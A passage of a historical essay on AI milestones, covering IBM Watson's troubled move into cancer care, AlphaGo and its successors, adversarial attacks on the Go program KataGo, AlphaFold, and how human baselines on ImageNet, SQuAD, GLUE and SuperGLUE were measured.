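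Ferrucci, Levas and colleagues turned next to medicine. In *Watson* (2013), they presented a plan for a system that would support doctors' decisions with evidence. They first tested Watson on Doctor's Dilemma, a quiz for trainee doctors that resembles *Jeopardy!*. After they gave it medical reference works and 5,000 training questions, the right answer appeared among its top ten for 77% of 188 new questions, up from 49%.

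William Hersh, a professor of medical informatics, welcomed the study but found it thin. In The Health Care Blog's *Chapter Nine*, he noted that the paper gave three sample questions and that Google's top result answered each one. The researchers did not compare Watson with other search systems, publish the 188 test questions, or test whether Watson gave practising doctors new information or changed their decisions.

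A later experiment used questions closer to a doctor's work. In *WatsonPaths*, Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2017) collected multiple-choice medical exam questions, each with a paragraph describing a patient. The answer to such a question seldom appears in a single document. A doctor may have to infer anaemia from a blood test and connect it to the patient's kidney failure before naming the cause. The researchers therefore built WatsonPaths, a system that split each case into smaller factual questions, put those to Watson and combined the answers.

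| System | Correct on 500 unseen exam questions |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | About 19.8% |
| Simple text search | 30.6% |
| Watson, adapted to medicine | 42.0% |
| WatsonPaths | 48.0% |

A candidate who knew 28% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same as the adapted Watson. Lally and colleagues explained that Watson did well when one phrase in a question pointed strongly to a diagnosis, and worse when it had to combine several facts. They added that irrelevant details in a long question could lower the score of the right answer, and that medical records often contain many such details.

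### The warning and the promises

The day after the 2011 victory, IBM advertised that it was already exploring uses for Watson in health care, finance, law and academia. *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021) reports that Ferrucci had been telling colleagues to be careful what they promised. He explained that the team had engineered Watson to identify word patterns and predict answers to trivia questions, and that it might well fail a reading test for seven-year-olds. He recalled that this "wasn't the marketing message." He left IBM in 2012.

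This account relies on Ferrucci's memory ten years later. He had been more hopeful in print in 2010, when *Building Watson* called DeepQA effective and extensible and reported that work on medicine had begun. The two positions are compatible, because a design can be worth adapting to medicine even if the existing machine is not ready for sale.

Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson* reported just after the match that IBM and the speech-recognition company Nuance were planning a medical system that could be ready in as little as 18 months. IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, later called health care the company's "moon shot", and television advertisements showed Watson chatting with Bob Dylan and Serena Williams.

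Some of IBM's own presentations were much more careful. Martin Kohn, a chief medical scientist at IBM Research, told a health-care audience that the quiz system worked only in English, had static content, and needed a history of questions and answers to train on (*Clinical Decision Support*, Kohn, 2012). In *Putting IBM Watson to Work In Healthcare* (Kohn, 2012), he wrote that "Watson does not make a diagnosis". He also suggested that the software for comparing dates could track the order in which symptoms appeared, and that engineers could rework the geography programs to follow a pain as it moved up an arm. But they would need new software to match patients' everyday words to medical terms.

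Kohn told Lohr that he had recommended narrow demonstrations, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug, instead of advice on treating cancer. "I was told I didn't understand," he said.

### MD Anderson

The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston was among IBM's first medical partners. Its project, the Oncology Expert Advisor, was supposed to read the records of patients with lung cancer or leukaemia, suggest care and match patients with clinical trials, according to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). The hospital shelved it in late 2016, after about four years, without putting it into regular use.

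A University of Texas audit put the cost of MD Anderson's Watson project at $62.1 million. Much of that went to outside consultants, so IBM did not receive the full amount. The audit was a review of procurement procedures, according to its title as given in Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*, so it is good evidence of how the hospital spent the money but not of how well Watson worked. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) reported that the audit found the hospital had skirted the university's purchasing rules. According to a passage quoted in Databahn's *MD Anderson IBM Watson*, the project had also bypassed the hospital's normal IT approval process.

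Lynda Chin, who led the project until she left MD Anderson in 2015, described the technical problems to the medical news site STAT, whose investigation appears in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Chin said that getting Watson to understand doctors' notes, which are full of abbreviations, mistakes and personal shorthand, had proved much harder than people expected. She considered the shortage of data an even bigger obstacle. A hospital might have 10,000 lung cancer patients, which is too few to show how small groups of similar patients respond to different treatments.

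| Problem at MD Anderson | Type of cause | Would better AI have solved it? |
|---|---|---|
| Watson had trouble reading doctors' notes and patient histories | Technology | Mostly |
| The hospital changed its records system, and Watson could not reach the new data | Records | No |
| No network of hospitals supplied data on enough patients | Data | Only in part |
| The project skirted purchasing and approval rules | Contracting | No |
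| IBM and the hospital began with live cancer care, one of the hardest uses | Management | Only if it had been far better |

The failure is therefore weaker evidence against Watson's technology than the $62 million headline suggests. Even a system that read every note perfectly would have lost access to the records. But Watson could not read the notes well, though IBM's publicity had led buyers to expect that it could.

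### Watson for Oncology

IBM developed a separate product, Watson for Oncology, with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. A hospital entered a patient's details, and the system listed treatments in green (recommended), orange (worth considering) or red (not recommended). It also showed relevant medical articles.

STAT found that a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had taught Watson which treatments they preferred for which patients, and that it searched the medical literature only for supporting material. Many users believed its advice came from the literature itself. Reporters watched three of the doctors and five IBM engineers work through cases of bladder cancer. For patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, the doctors had little evidence to go on, but they still had to choose a colour to rate each treatment. The system did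 not learn from whether patients lived or died. After nearly six years, it covered seven types of cancer.

The *Jeopardy!* machine used DeepQA's methods to find answers in text that nobody had prepared for the questions. For Watson for Oncology's central task, choosing a treatment, IBM replaced those methods with specialists' expertise, entered by hand. The system's weaknesses therefore show little about whether DeepQA's methods could have worked in medicine.

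Most studies of Watson for Oncology measured concordance, the share of cases in which the system and a hospital's own doctors agreed. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (2026), a systematic review, found 26 studies of the system, in which agreement ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%. Agreement was generally lower for advanced cancers, older patients and places with limited access to the recommended drugs.

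Single figures could also mislead. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, current applications and future role* describes a study of 638 breast cancer patients that found 90% agreement overall, but nearly 80% for cancer that had not spread and 45% for cancer that had. An average cannot be higher than both of the rates it combines, so these figures must be based on different definitions of agreement.

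High concordance would not have proved much. A system that always agrees with a hospital's specialists gives them no new advice, and one that disagrees may be better or worse than they are. Finding out would have required a study of patient outcomes, and IBM had not published one when STAT investigated in 2017. Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, replied that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes either. The comparison is poor because the result of jumping without a parachute is obvious, whereas cancer patients without Watson still had doctors.

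Some users were satisfied with Watson. At a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists, general doctors followed its suggestions nearly every time. In India, a doctor at Manipal Hospitals said that Watson's advice usually matched that of a board of 20 physicians, which could discuss only about one case in six. Advice from a leading cancer centre could well have helped in both places, even though the computer had not derived it independently.

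### The sale and IBM's defence

IBM made Watson Health a separate business in 2015 and spent more than $4 billion on companies that owned medical data. The largest purchase that STAT mentioned was Truven, which cost $2.6 billion and gave IBM access to 100 million patient records. By the end of 2020, IBM had discontinued its genetics product and shelved Watson for Oncology. In 2022 it sold Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative, according to the encyclopedia entry *IBM Watson*. IBM did not disclose the price.

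IBM described Watson as a learning journey. Rob Thomas, the executive in charge of it in 2021, told Lohr that wrong turns are normal when a company tries to sell pioneering technology. IBM also counted 40,000 Watson customers in 20 industries, mostly using its tools for routine work such as answering customers' questions. The Allen Institute for AI compared these tools with those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google for the *New York Times* and found that they did as well on standard language tasks, and sometimes better.

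This fairly answers the charge that Watson was nothing but advertising, and it supports Kohn's advice to start with narrow uses. But by then "Watson" was the name of a collection of products, and their sales are weak evidence of how much of the quiz machine's design they still used. Other researchers were already moving away from that design. *Master clinical medical knowledge at certificated-doctor-level with deep learning model* (2018) praised Watson as a hallmark in question answering, but avoided building a similar collection of hand-engineered parts by using neural networks trained as a whole.

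### Who was misled?

The clearest evidence of a mistake is that IBM's own management committed billions of dollars after hearing warnings from Ferrucci and Kohn. Lohr's sources blamed this partly on executives with backgrounds in sales and services, who did not realise how closely the team had tailored Watson to a quiz. The quiz win was probably one of several causes, as IBM's revenue was falling and it badly needed a new business.

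Some buyers also misunderstood what they were getting. Cancer specialists at the University of North Carolina had seen Watson on television and assumed it was an answer machine, and they and IBM's engineers took about a year to understand each other. A doctor in Florida told patients that Watson gave them a "worldwide consultation", although its recommendations came from one hospital in New York. IBM's marketing, as well as the quiz win, encouraged such beliefs.

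Most hospitals never bought Watson for Oncology. By 2017, a little over 50 had agreed to use it, only two of them in the United States. One Danish hospital compared Watson's advice with its own doctors' decisions, found 33% agreement and rejected the system. This comparison cost far less than the MD Anderson project and was more useful to the hospital than Watson's Jeopardy results.

Doctors who wrote about Watson were divided. Hersh complained early on that most of what he read about Watson was news articles and press releases. *Clinical decision support systems for improving diagnostic accuracy and achieving precision medicine* (2015) was enthusiastic, although it acknowledged that there were no peer-reviewed results and relied on an insurer's report of encouraging results in 1,500 cases.

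Investors' views of Watson are harder to judge. IBM's share price fell by more than 10% in the decade after the match, while the share prices of Amazon, Microsoft and Google multiplied. But IBM had many other troubles, and nobody has worked out how much of its share price depended on hopes for Watson. At least one financial firm, Jefferies, warned in 2017 that IBM was losing ground to competitors in AI.

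There is little sign that Watson misled AI researchers as a group, though no survey recorded their expectations before and after the match. Some greatly admired the victory, but that did not commit them to a forecast about hospitals, and many outside researchers dismissed the later Watson business as mainly a branding campaign. Watson's failure in hospitals could also mislead people into concluding that computers would remain poor at medical questions, but within a few years language models with a quite different design began to pass medical exams.

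## AlphaGo and its successors, 2015 to 2024

Go is an Asian board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround territory, and captures enemy stones by surrounding them. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, developed a Go program called AlphaGo. In October 2015, eighteen years after Deep Blue's victory, AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a head start. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

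### Why the chess method failed

A chess program looks several moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. Both steps are much harder in Go. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) put the average number of legal moves at about 200 in Go and 35 in chess. The first player in Go has 361 choices for the opening move. Two moves by each side produce about 1.6 billion sequences in Go and 1.5 million in chess. The newspaper calculated that a Go machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 half-moves ahead, even with pruning.

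Scoring positions was the bigger obstacle. All Go stones are alike, and a large group is worthless if the opponent can capture it, which may depend on a single stone. David Levy, the chess player who had won his bet against John McCarthy, said in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* that experts often could not explain why one position was better than another, except to say that one side's stones had "better shape", which programmers could not turn into a formula.

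From about 2005, programmers began scoring positions without the formula. Their programs played random moves from a position until the game ended, repeated this many times, and used the share of wins as the score. Monte Carlo tree search does this while concentrating on the moves that have done best so far. In 2014, Jonathan Schaeffer and two colleagues reported in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* that such programs matched the best professionals on a small 9-by-9 board, but only strong amateurs on the full board.

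### When experts expected a win

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | When a computer would beat the best players |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Piet Hut, astrophysicist and Go enthusiast | Perhaps in a hundred years, or even later |
| About 2004 | Jonathan Schaeffer, author of the checkers program Chinook | Not in his lifetime |
| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief designer | Within ten years |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom, author of the Go program Crazy Stone | Maybe in ten years |
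| Before 2016 | David Levy | About 2035 |

By 2014, Schaeffer had come to think that a computer win might be near. Toby Manning, who refereed AlphaGo's match against the European champion, Fan Hui, told Scientific American he had expected Fan to win. Lee Sedol was confident too, according to Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), published six weeks before his own match.

Only Hsu predicted the date correctly, but he was wrong about the method. In *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007), he proposed a brute-force machine up to a million times as fast as Deep Blue, whereas AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. Levy had reasoned that programmers could not make quick progress while experts were unable to put their knowledge into words, but AlphaGo learned from records of experts' games without needing their explanations.

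The common claim that experts in 2016 thought a win was still ten years away rests on weaker evidence than it seems to. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that people had believed the feat to be at least a decade away, citing two research surveys from 2000 and 2002 and a magazine article from 2014. A forecast in 2002 that a win would take at least ten years is consistent with a win in 2015. Manning separately reported a general feeling among Go players that it would take another ten years or so. The forecasts in the table also clearly tend to put the win too late, but they are a handful of well-known remarks, and Schaeffer had already changed his mind.

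### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks like those that had recently transformed image recognition. DeepMind trained the main networks in three stages.

The first was a policy network, which assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. The team trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server, adjusting it to make the human's move more probable. On positions it had not seen, its first choice matched the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best result from other research groups.

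Next, a copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's moves less probable. After one day, or about 1.3 million games, the new network beat the original more than 80% of the time. Without looking ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations for every move.

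The third stage produced a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. This was the scoring formula that nobody had been able to write by hand. The first attempt failed because consecutive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. The team therefore generated 30 million new positions, each from a different game of self-play.

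During a match, the policy network suggested which moves to examine. Each simulation moved down the tree of possible continuations by choosing the move with the highest value of, in simplified form,

Q + c × P ÷ (1 + N)

Here Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, P is the policy network's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets how much the program explores. In an invented example with c = 1, move A has P = 0.5 and an average result of 0.55 after nine tries, so it scores 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.60. Move B has P = 0.3 and an average of 0.48 after one try, so it scores 0.48 + 0.15 = 0.63. The search tries B next, although A has the higher average. If the second try lowers B's average to 0.40, B's score falls to 0.50 and the search returns to A.

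When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game. After the simulations ended, it played the move it had tried most often. The search worked better with the policy network trained on human games than with the stronger self-play version, presumably because people consider a wider range of good moves.

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo with parts removed, which showed outsiders what made it succeed. Outsiders usually can't tell this about a milestone program. The learned networks and the search both mattered a great deal. On the Elo rating scale, the full single-machine version scored 2,890. The score fell to 2,416 without the value network, to 2,177 without the simulated games, and to 1,517 with only the policy network and no search. Crazy Stone, the best rival program, scored 1,929.

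DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo has 20 authors. The single-machine version of the program ran on 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics chips, but DeepMind used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips for the match against Fan Hui. AlphaGo won all five formal games and lost two of the five faster, informal games. DeepMind did not publish the project's cost.

### What each successor removed

The first AlphaGo still relied on human games and some hand-made Go features. DeepMind's later programs showed how much of this was necessary.

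| Program | What DeepMind removed | What the program still needed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games and hand-made features | The rules of Go, and a design that used the board's symmetry |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Design specific to Go | The rules of each game, and separate training for each |
| MuZero (2019) | Rules for looking ahead | The legal moves in the current position, and a score to learn from |

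AlphaGo Zero began by playing at random. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain how it improved in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A search finds better moves than the network would choose alone, and the network learns to imitate the search and to predict the winner. The improved network then makes the next search better. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The team also trained the same kind of network on human games, and it predicted human moves better but lost to the self-taught program.

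In that match AlphaGo Zero ran on only 4 of Google's specialised AI chips, while the older version used 48. Training took far more hardware, because the program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, at about 0.4 seconds per move. If a game lasts 200 moves, one machine would have needed about 12 years to play them all, so finishing in three days would have taken roughly 1,500 machines running at once.

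AlphaZero applied nearly the same design to Go, chess and shogi. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. MuZero also learned its own model of how moves change a game. It matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a record on a collection of 57 Atari video games.

AlphaGo and its successors provided much better evidence of transfer than Deep Blue did. By the 1980s, according to the Computer History Museum, progress in chess had become "a computer design problem, not an AI problem". DeepMind removed one specialised part of AlphaGo after another, and its programs stayed as strong or became stronger. But only the methods transferred. DeepMind trained a new AlphaZero network for each game, and the one that learned Go could not play chess. Silver and colleagues also acknowledged that their approach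 applied most directly to games with two opposed players and no hidden information.

### StarCraft and Dota

Video games are in some ways harder for a computer than Go, because players act continuously and cannot see everything their opponents do. OpenAI's program for Dota 2 made up for this with practice. It played the equivalent of 180 years of games against itself every day, according to TechTalks' *All the important games artificial intelligence has conquered*, and OpenAI spent ten months training the version that beat the world champions.

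OpenAI also simplified the game at first. Canaan and colleagues report that early team matches allowed only some of the characters, left out a powerful monster that teams often fight over, and gave each player an indestructible courier to carry items. OpenAI had dropped most of these restrictions, but not the limit on characters, by the time the program lost to professionals in August 2018.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, beat two professionals in private matches while it could observe the whole map at once, except for areas that none of its units could see. DeepMind then made it move a camera around the map as people do, and it lost a live match to one of the same players. Critics also objected that it controlled many units at once with inhuman efficiency. The commentator Haomiao Huang replied that this was good for research, because a system meant for real problems should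 exploit its advantages. That is a fair defence of AlphaStar as engineering, but accepting it means accepting that the wins did not show better strategy. Later in 2019, with tighter limits on its speed, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of ranked players.

OpenAI used the Dota program's training code to teach a robot hand to turn a block in its fingers. It later trained the first version of ChatGPT partly with PPO, the learning algorithm behind the Dota program. Dota showed that PPO worked at a large scale, but OpenAI did not create PPO for Dota and had published it as a general method in 2017.

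### A simple strategy that beats superhuman Go programs

In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found a serious flaw in Go programs that were far stronger than any human. Their paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describes an attack on KataGo, a free program that learned mainly through self-play in the manner of AlphaZero. They kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary could consult KataGo's network to predict how KataGo would reply. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

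The adversary learned to place a small group of stones that KataGo would encircle, and then to slowly surround KataGo's ring. KataGo did not recognise the danger until it was too late, and lost every stone in the ring. Although the adversary was not good at Go in general, it won 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings and all of its games when KataGo did not search.

People could use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 online games against a program based on KataGo, without a computer's help. The adversary won only a few per cent of its games against two other self-taught programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, but Pelrine also beat Leela Zero. This suggests that the flaw was not unique to KataGo.

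In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Pelrine and colleagues tested three ways to defend Go AIs against adversarial attacks. Each stopped some known attacks, but newly trained adversaries defeated all three.

| Attempted fix | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Adding examples of the ring attack to KataGo's training | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive adversaries | 81% |
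| Replacing the network with a different design, a vision transformer | 78% |

A match against a champion was unlikely to expose this flaw, because champions try to play well and the ring strategy is bad Go. The researchers could also play huge numbers of games against a program that never changed, which Lee Sedol could not do. KataGo still beats anyone who plays normally. Its results against strong players are therefore a good guide to how it will do against other strong players, but a poor one to how a similar system would do in a job where people have a reason to look for its weaknesses. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders could not test it in the same way.

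### Proteins and mathematics

DeepMind presented AlphaGo from the start as more than a Go program. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* that he hoped the methods could one day help with problems such as climate change. The company's greatest scientific success since then has been AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

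AlphaFold succeeded in CASP, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins. Like the driving races, CASP tested something people wanted done anyway. Every two years the organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, and entrants predict each shape from the protein's chemical sequence. In 2020, the second version of AlphaFold reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is comparable to a laboratory measurement. By 2022 DeepMind had released more than 200 million predicted structures, and in 2024 Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with the biochemist David Baker.

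AlphaFold is weak evidence that AlphaGo's methods transferred. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 known protein structures and from comparisons between related proteins. It used neither self-play nor tree search, and its designers built in knowledge of geometry and biology, whereas AlphaGo Zero's designers had tried to remove as much Go knowledge as possible. The two projects did share general deep-learning techniques, Google's computers and some staff. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, is an author of the main papers on both versions of AlphaFold. Google had bought DeepMind well before AlphaGo's first victory, so DeepMind's funding did not originate with its success at Go, though that success probably helped DeepMind keep it.

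In 2022 DeepMind applied a version of AlphaZero to a mathematical problem, the search for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). The program, AlphaTensor, treated the search as a single-player game. For four-by-four matrices in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, it found a procedure with 47 multiplications. The previous best, from 1969, needed 49.

In 2024, AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's style of reinforcement learning. It wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean. One solution took three days, while human contestants get nine hours for all six problems.

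Mathematics suited these methods because a proof checker, like the rules of Go, can determine whether a program has succeeded. Success was also easy to measure in MuZero's best-known practical use, choosing compression settings for YouTube videos. It reduced the data the videos needed by about 4%, which a computer can measure automatically. The results of climate policy can't be scored as quickly or with as much certainty.

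### What people said about general AI

In 1997 the New York Times wrote that a computer victory over a Go champion would be a sign that AI was truly becoming "as good as the real thing". Silver and colleagues claimed less when AlphaGo won, writing that the victory gave hope of reaching human-level performance in other domains that seemed intractable. Results in protein structure prediction and olympiad mathematics soon fulfilled that hope. The computer scientist Satinder Singh, quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), concluded from AlphaGo Zero that systems based on reinforcement learning can do much better than those that rely on human expertise. This was true of Go, but AlphaFold succeeded with a great deal of human expertise.

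Canaan and colleagues found a press article that said AlphaGo Zero had become "smart and self-aware", which nothing in its design supports. Other writers disagreed about the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee, which no commentator had expected. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos called it creative, while the AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan credited the programmers.

Several researchers objected to drawing general conclusions from one game. Togelius (2016), in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, warned that better play at one game does not necessarily advance AI. His example was a car-racing contest in which early entrants used neural networks to stay on the track, and later ones replaced them with simple hand-written steering. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of deep learning, argued that AlphaGo Zero had not started from a blank slate, because its designers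 had supplied the tree search and the rules. He also noted that AlphaGo Zero could not play a variation of Go without new training. MuZero later addressed part of the objection about rules, but not the one about retraining.

In 2017 Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, listed the features that made Go unusually well suited to AlphaGo's methods. Go involves no chance, both players see the whole board, and a perfect simulator lets a program practise as much as the computing budget allows. His list was a good guide to where the methods would spread next.

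AlphaGo Zero also reopened an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky took the program's rapid rise from random play as evidence that a simple design could become extremely capable very quickly, with little human knowledge. Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists, and that these had not produced general intelligence. Hanson was right that one more such tool did not settle the matter. But AlphaGo Zero, unlike sorting methods, was evidence against the view that expert skill always requires a large store of human knowledge.

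During the Lee Sedol match, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, responded to a claim that true AI needed no more big breakthroughs by calling it ridiculous. He argued that most human and animal learning happens without rewards or labelled examples, and compared this kind of learning to a cake on which reinforcement learning was only the cherry. Later language models fit his description fairly well, since their developers first trained them to predict enormous amounts of ordinary text and then used reinforcement learning to improve them.

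## Image and language benchmarks, 2009 to 2024

AlphaGo's neural networks were similar to those in image-recognition programs that had become famous through a benchmark called ImageNet. A benchmark has no public match against a champion, so it becomes a prestige problem more gradually than a game does. Its creators set up a public leaderboard, someone measures how well people do on the same questions, and reporters write about the first system to score above "human level".

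SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, went through all of this in under two years. In January 2018 systems from Alibaba and Microsoft scored slightly above the human score of 82.3%, and *Newsweek* announced that "Robots Can Now Read Better Than Humans". Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) explain in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* how the human score was produced. Online workers, paid $9 an hour and advised to answer five questions in two minutes, marked the shortest piece of text that answered each question. A worker's answer counted as correct only if it matched the others', so "in 1990" was wrong if the others had marked "1990". The human score therefore measured how often hurried people picked exactly the same words, which is less often than they understood the passage.

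### ImageNet and its human figure

Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the internet, in 2009. They had paid online workers to check what each one showed. By August 2014 it held 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). An annual competition, which began in 2010, used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training pictures. From 2011 the organisers kept the test labels secret. Each picture has one official label but may show several things, so a program gets five guesses per picture. The top-5 error is the share of pictures for which none of the five matches the label.

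| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners, hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox, hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, University of Toronto | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, Google | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet, Microsoft | 3.6% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen, China | 3.0% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.3% |

Before 2012, the winners had used features that people designed, such as descriptions of edges and textures. That year, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won with a large neural network that learned its own features, using graphics chips to make the computation practical. The next-best team had an error rate of 26.2%, almost ten points higher than theirs. By 2014, all the top entrants used networks of the same general type. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017) described the last winner, and the organisers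 then retired the classification contest.

The human figure came from very few people. One annotator practised on 500 pictures, then labelled 1,500 test pictures and got 5.1% wrong, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same pictures. A second practised on only 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. About half of the second annotator's mistakes came from overlooking the right category in the list of 1,000. The first annotator's 5.1% became the "human level", but if the organisers had used the second annotator's 12.0%, machines would have passed that level in 2013.

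In February 2015 a Microsoft team reported the first result below the human figure, an error of 4.94%. The human figure was based on only 1,500 pictures and had a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.1 points, so the lead of 0.16 points was well within it. The team warned in its paper, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), that the result did not show that machines outperform human vision in general. The team's program was good at telling apart 120 breeds of dog, which most people cannot do, but it failed on 38% of the pictures labelled "spotlight".

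In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues compared people and models more carefully. They trained five people to label the pictures and accepted any label that correctly described a picture. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five, so by this measure the announcements of 2015 were about five years early. On the 590 categories of objects, people were still 4% more accurate than the best model.

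### New pictures, lower scores

For almost a decade, researchers had tuned their programs to do well on the same test pictures. To see whether the progress was real, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 pictures. They took the pictures from the same website and a similar period as the originals, and gave workers the same instructions. The table shows how often a model's first guess was right.

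| Model | Original test pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (best on the original set) | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

Chance cannot explain the drop, because it shifts a score by only about one point either way in a set of 10,000. Tuning to the old pictures is also an unlikely cause, because each extra point on the old set came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If newer models had owed their scores to tuning, they would have lost more than older ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that their pictures were slightly harder, and they could recover the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest ones. The added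 difficulty did not affect people, who scored the same on both sets according to Shankar and colleagues.

ImageNet scores were thus good for comparing models but did not reliably show how often a model would be right elsewhere. Later work weakened the case for using them even to compare the newest models. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the old pictures and found that recent gains were substantially smaller than the official labels suggested. This is compatible with the findings of Recht and colleagues, who had copied the original labelling procedure, so a model that had learned the procedure's quirks would have kept its advantage on their pictures.

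### GLUE, SuperGLUE and Winograd schemas

Language researchers also wanted a common test. GLUE, which appeared in 2018, combined nine tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another, and averaged the results into a single score. It was meant to measure progress towards general language understanding.

Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, put human performance on the GLUE benchmark at 87.1. They called this a conservative estimate because their workers were non-experts who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. The best system scored 83.9 on 24 May 2019, and by early July one had reached 88.4.

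Systems beat the average person on GLUE's main score without needing the language understanding that the benchmark was named for. GLUE also included a diagnostic set of sentences that linguists had written to test particular points of grammar and logic. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported that the best systems scored 0.42 on this set, while people scored 0.80.

Wang and colleagues replaced GLUE with SuperGLUE, a set of eight tasks chosen partly because existing systems did badly on them. They expected the remaining gaps between systems and people on two tasks to be difficult to close. But systems passed the overall human score of 89.8 in January 2021, twenty months after the benchmark appeared, and by 2023 the best system outscored people on one of the two tasks and nearly matched them on the other.

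The task on which systems and people scored nearly the same used Winograd schemas, which Hector Levesque and colleagues had proposed as a test of common sense. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the reader must work out what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer, so simple word counts should not help. The best program in a 2016 contest got 58%, little better than guessing. In 2019 systems reached 90.4% on GLUE's version, partly by training on extra sentences of the same kind. By 2023 the best system had 98.6% on SuperGLUE's version, missing two of only 146 test questions, while people scored 100%.

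In 2019, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues tested whether this was common sense. They wrote thousands of new schemas and filtered out any that a program could solve from word associations. The best systems scored between 59% and 79%, while people scored 94%. The original test had therefore been easier than it looked, though later language models also did much better on the new one.

Declerck and colleagues found that the human scores on SuperGLUE were also a weak basis for comparison. On one task, people answered only 3% of the questions that the machines did. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. Some of the official answers were wrong.

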